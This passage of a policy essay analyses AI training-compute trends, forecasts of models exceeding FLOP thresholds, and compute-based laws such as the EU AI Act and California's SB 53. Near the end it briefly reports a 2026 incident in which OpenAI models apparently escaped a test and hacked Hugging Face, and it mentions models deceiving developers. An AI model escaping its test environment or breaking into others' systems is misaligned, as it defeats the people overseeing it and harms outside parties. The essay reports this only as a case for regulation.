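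Kaplan's word "dominated" is therefore a little strong for the whole field, but it may well be right for Anthropic. If Claude 3 Opus took 1.6×10^25 FLOP in early 2024, then compute for most of the company's models grew at most about 2.5-fold a year between then and early 2026. At the sixfold rate, algorithms would then account for at least two thirds of the progress.

Much of the recent gain in capability came after pretraining. 机器之心 reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a pretraining loss of 0.279, yet scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. Pretraining loss therefore can't simply replace compute as a measure of progress.

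Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. No model with a compute estimate exceeded Gemini Ultra's training compute that year, so someone tracking only the largest known training run would have seen no progress.

Counting the developers who can build a model of a given ability therefore requires tracking smaller and smaller training runs. Chips also get cheaper, by a factor of 1.3 a year according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Combined with a threefold annual efficiency gain, that would cut the cost of a given capability about fourfold a year. With a sixfold gain, the cost would fall nearly eightfold. Anthropic has drawn a similar conclusion for the law and proposed a lower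 compute threshold.

### Why compute still matters

Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Developers need it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning, even when the final training run is small. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in just the third quarter of 2026. Some of that presumably pays for answering customers' requests, but a company would have less reason to spend so much if it could make progress from ideas alone.

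Algorithmic progress itself depends on compute, because researchers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here includes work by AI. With the same labour, four times the research compute would make progress about 1.9 times as fast. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had attributed 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that the share drops below half once you account for the growth in research compute. The exponents are assumptions, but Tadepalli maintains that the main result does not depend on this equation.

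More compute still produces a better model when the methods stay the same. A rival that copied all of Anthropic's methods could not match its best models without enough chips. Nesov guesses, for illustration, that Claude Fable 5 took 3×10^26 FLOP to train. If newer methods cut the compute needed to a third, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP.

Data on compute can also help forecast progress. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, which has let them expand faster than total supply. Once they use most of it, their growth will depend on how fast manufacturers can make chips, and progress could slow. Test scores would show a slowdown only after it had begun.

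The most useful figures for these purposes are a developer's total compute and how it is divided between research, training and customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how developers allocate their compute, how much of their research is done by AI, and how well they oversee their AI agents.

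## What the counts mean for laws based on compute thresholds

Several laws cover AI models or developers based on training compute. Their thresholds range from 10^23 FLOP, the cutoff for Epoch AI's list, to 10^26 FLOP.

| Law or guidance | Threshold | Duties above the threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Tell the government about training plans and share safety-test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
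| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| European Commission guidelines on the Act | 10^23 FLOP and the ability to generate language, images or video | Keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of training data | Published in July 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Publish a transparency report; with revenue above $500 million, also a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
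| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP and revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report safety incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes President Biden's order as the first working example of a compute threshold. President Trump revoked the order on taking office. The safety tests it covered were red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave (*Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). The order's threshold for biology matches Epoch AI's cutoff of 10^23 operations, but it could have applied to only a few models on the list, such as those that process protein sequences.

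The EU uses two compute thresholds. The Commission treats training compute above 10^23 FLOP as an indication that a model is general-purpose, rather than a strict test. Above 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The developer can contest this, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

The Commission's draft guidelines used a threshold of 10^22 operations. The Commission described the final figure, 10^23, as roughly the compute needed to train a model with 1 billion parameters on a large amount of data. This explanation doesn't depend on Epoch AI's list, so it may be a coincidence that both use 10^23.

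California's law requires any developer that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP to publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified one, according to the National Law Review. Large developers must also explain how they manage catastrophic risks, which the California Assembly analysis of the bill describes as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

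California's law counts the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold of 10^26 operations, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. Epoch AI records fine-tuning separately, so a model slightly below 10^26 in Epoch's data could be above the legal threshold. New York and Illinois have since passed laws with similar requirements, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

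### The argument for raising thresholds

Rahman and colleagues observed that after the first model at a given scale appeared, others followed at an increasing rate. A fixed threshold that at first covers a few leading models will therefore end up covering many ordinary ones. They concluded that regulators may need to raise thresholds to keep the focus on the most advanced models.

The later counts support this, even allowing for the older models that Epoch AI added afterwards. For example, the number of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP rose from one in March 2023 to over 30 by June 2025.

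Falling costs are one reason the number of large models is increasing. At AWS's 2026 price for reserved A100s, 10^25 FLOP costs about $33 million and 10^26 about $330 million, and newer chips can do the same work for less. If the price of computation keeps falling by a factor of about 1.3 each year, the cost of a given training run will halve in under three years. Budgets have grown much faster than costs have fallen, so most of the increase in large models comes from developers spending more.

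### How many models will pass

Two forecasts from spring 2025 estimate how quickly the numbers will grow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected the total compute that developers will use for training and divided it among models of different sizes. For the end of 2028, their 90 percent intervals are 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP, with a median of 165, and 45 to 148 above 10^26, with a median of 81. They also expect each year to add more models than the year before.

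Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from the largest training run instead:

largest run ≈ spending on hardware × computing speed per dollar × training time

Epoch AI then adds the smaller runs. From 2010 to 2024, a few models each year came close to the largest run and many more used far less compute. Epoch AI assumes that future models will be spread out in a similar way, adjusts the number near the largest run, and draws a sample as large as the number of models it expects that year. The forecast is the number of sampled models above a threshold.

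Three of the inputs vary between scenarios:

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest run in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, models with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The median scenario continues past trends, with the largest run growing 4.6-fold a year. Epoch AI first assumed that the largest cluster in that scenario would cost about $300 billion, but lowered the figure after finding that the projected training runs together would need an implausible amount of electricity. The aggressive scenario would still need about 700 gigawatts, which Epoch AI considers plausible but unlikely.

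By 2030, the assumption about models near the largest run has little effect on the number of models above 10^26 operations. The largest runs will be far above that threshold, so most models that exceed it will use much less compute than the largest runs. The total number of models and the distribution of compute among them affect the count more.

"Notable" models are those that are highly cited, widely used, expensive to train, historically important or the best at some task when released. Counting only these leaves out few models at the frontier but many that used less compute. When Epoch AI made the forecast, it knew of at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 FLOP, but only 84 were notable and had a compute estimate. If 10^26 becomes an ordinary amount of compute by 2030, the forecast of 235 could be much too low for the same reason.

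The two forecasts nearly agree for the end of 2026, when Kumar and Manning expect 24 models trained with more than 10^26 operations and Epoch AI expects about 30. But Epoch AI's median reaches 80 by the start of 2028, about a year before Kumar and Manning's does.

Kumar and Manning's forecast for models above 10^25 FLOP looks reasonable so far. Their median for the end of 2026 is 77 models. If developers had kept adding about two a month to the 33 that Epoch AI listed in mid-2025, the total would now be about 69.

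The forecast counts of models above 10^26 FLOP look too high. If the largest training run had grown 4.6-fold a year since Grok-3, it would now use about 7×10^27 FLOP, fourteen times the estimate for Grok 4, the largest known run. Anthropic, which releases many leading models, also kept most of its 2026 models below 10^26 FLOP. Undisclosed models could account for some of the shortfall, but both forecasts were based on developers continuing to scale up training runs, and at least one developer found another way to make progress.

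### Thresholds that move with the frontier

A relative threshold rises with the largest training run. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, a threshold set at one tenth of the largest run to date would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, so a regulator's workload would stay about the same.

Such a threshold could move suddenly. Until February 2025, the largest known run was Gemini Ultra's 5.0×10^25 FLOP, which would have put the threshold at 5.0×10^24. When xAI released Grok-3, the threshold would have jumped to 4.6×10^25 in a day. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1-405B would both have dropped below it, although neither had become safer or less capable.

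Developers would also have trouble knowing whether the law applied to them, because that would depend on the size of a competitor's training run, which the competitor might keep secret. California's law directs the state's technology department to prefer definitions that a developer can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. A threshold that changes automatically is hard to apply in advance and hard to verify. A regulator could avoid much of the problem by reviewing the threshold once a year and announcing it in advance.

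California has chosen a similar approach, requiring the department to review the definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains this as a response to the risk that the law would cover more and more developers. In the EU, the Commission can amend the 10^25 figure itself, and a report by its Joint Research Centre includes a framework for adjusting it. LawAI argues that naming a capable body to make such updates is critical to keeping a policy current.

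### Why a model count is not a count of regulated models

A regulator could have far fewer models to supervise than Epoch AI counted. The EU AI Act applies to models that developers place on the EU market. China has the most models in Epoch AI's later data, but the Commission does not have to supervise a Chinese model that nobody offers in the EU.

Whether a law applies also depends on the type of model. AlphaGo Zero, which plays Go, appeared in the original count, but it generates no language, images or video, so it wouldn't meet the Commission's criterion for a general-purpose model. The criterion excludes few models, since about 90 percent of those on Epoch AI's list handle language. For now, release dates make more difference. Developers whose models were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and California requires transparency reports only for new or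 substantially modified models.

The count can rise or fall depending on how modified versions are treated. Epoch AI's forecast counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because the Chinese company DeepSeek made the second by training the first further. A regulator might count them separately. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a company that modifies another's model as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Under California's higher threshold, a company becomes a frontier developer only if it uses, or intends to use, more than 10^26 FLOP itself.

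Public counts also omit models that developers keep for internal use, whereas California's definition includes developers that have only started training a frontier model. Because California places its duties on developers, the number of developers may be more useful for planning than the number of models. Epoch AI lists forecasting that number as a priority for future work.

The number of models a regulator can handle also depends on what the law requires. A small office could manage two hundred transparency reports but not two hundred rounds of government testing.

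### The case for a lower threshold

Anthropic wants to lower the threshold. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish argues that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP can miss capable models, IT之家 reports. When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called 10^26 a starting point. In its June framework for AI regulation, Anthropic (2026) proposed 10^25, but only for developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

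McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. This would be true if Anthropic trains more efficiently, because a rival's equivalent model might already be above 10^26 operations while Claude is below it. A company that asks for a rule covering more of its own models is at least not seeking an obvious exemption, although a large developer can afford compliance more easily than a small one.

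McCandlish's main example is a 2026 security incident. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, the repository that Epoch AI had searched for its list. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the hack. McCandlish blames this gap on the law's reliance on a compute threshold alone. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it.

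A lower threshold might not have solved the problem. Under Anthropic's framework, developers must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The framework's definition of an incident also covers stolen model weights, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developer, but none of these clearly describes a model breaking into another company's systems. Legislators who want such break-ins reported would need to change the definition as well as the threshold.

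David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects that a threshold of 10^25 operations is too low. He warned that an Anthropic-written bill that had been circulating in Congress would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The compute figures make this plausible for a law with no other test, since a well-funded startup could already afford a $33 million training run. But Anthropic's framework also includes a size test, which would exempt that startup until its revenue or research spending reached hundreds of millions of dollars.

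### Two purposes that pull in opposite directions

The proposals conflict because they have different aims. Rahman and colleagues describe what a threshold must do to single out the models trained with the most compute, and growth in training runs pushes that threshold up. Anthropic wants a threshold that catches models with dangerous capabilities, whatever their size, and better training methods push that one down.

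Suppose a regulator had set a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in March 2023, when it was about half of GPT-4's training compute. By December 2026, the two aims would call for very different figures:

| Aim | Threshold in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Stay at about half of the largest known run | 2.4×10^26 |
| Cover the same capability, if efficiency doubles each year | 7.5×10^23 |
| Cover the same capability, if efficiency triples each year | 1.7×10^23 |
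| Cover the same capability, if efficiency grows sixfold each year | 1.3×10^22 |

A threshold set at the first figure would cover only a few known models. With the threefold rate, the threshold would be close to Epoch AI's cutoff and would cover hundreds of models. Few people would want that, because models as capable as GPT-4 are now common and regulators have little reason to single them out. The useful level for a capability threshold is the point at which a model could cause serious harm, and nobody can identify that point from a chart of training compute.

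A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would also become outdated. In about 15 months at the sixfold rate, a developer could match today's 10^26 FLOP model with 10^25 FLOP. At the threefold rate, this would take about two years. Lowering the threshold would help for a while, but legislators would soon face the same choice again.

Newer training methods make the compute figure less reliable. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, pretraining once accounted for 90 to 99 percent of a model's training compute. Developers now also use larger models to generate training data or teach smaller ones, a process called distillation. If the law counts only the smaller model's own training, a capable model can fall below the threshold even if developing it took a great deal of compute.

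### Adding tests of capability or size

*Training Compute Thresholds* calls compute an imperfect proxy for risk, since some models trained with a lot of compute pose little danger and some trained with little compute could be very dangerous. A capability test would address the risk more directly. Anthropic says such a test may make sense later, as the compute needed to train dangerous models falls.

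However, by the time there is a model to test, the developer may have finished training without the security or oversight the law was meant to require. Compute therefore works better as a first filter. A regulator could use a fairly low threshold to decide which models need testing, and impose stricter duties only on those that show dangerous capabilities. More models would then need a basic test, but far fewer would need close supervision.

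Tests of developer size serve a different purpose, which is to keep costs away from small companies. They are also easy to check, because companies already track their revenue and spending. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold. It would cover any developer that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. At the 2026 A100 price, $5 million buys about 1.5×10^24 FLOP, so the bill could cover models well below Anthropic's proposed threshold.

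A test based on a developer's size can miss a dangerous model built by a small developer. Efficiency gains make such models more likely over time. A company that releases its model for free may also have little revenue, even if many people use the model. A law could also cover any model that fails a capability test, regardless of who built it.

California will have to consider these choices by 1 January 2027, when its technology department's first recommendations are due. The department must keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". When legislators wrote that, the obvious risk was that too many models would pass 10^26. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that some frontier models never reach it, so the same instruction could now justify a lower threshold. The department stopped taking public input through its form on 1 June 2026, six months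 before Anthropic published its compute figures.

Separate recommendations the state released in November would make the threshold matter less. They call for mandatory baseline safety standards for all AI companies, independent testing, and the power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).
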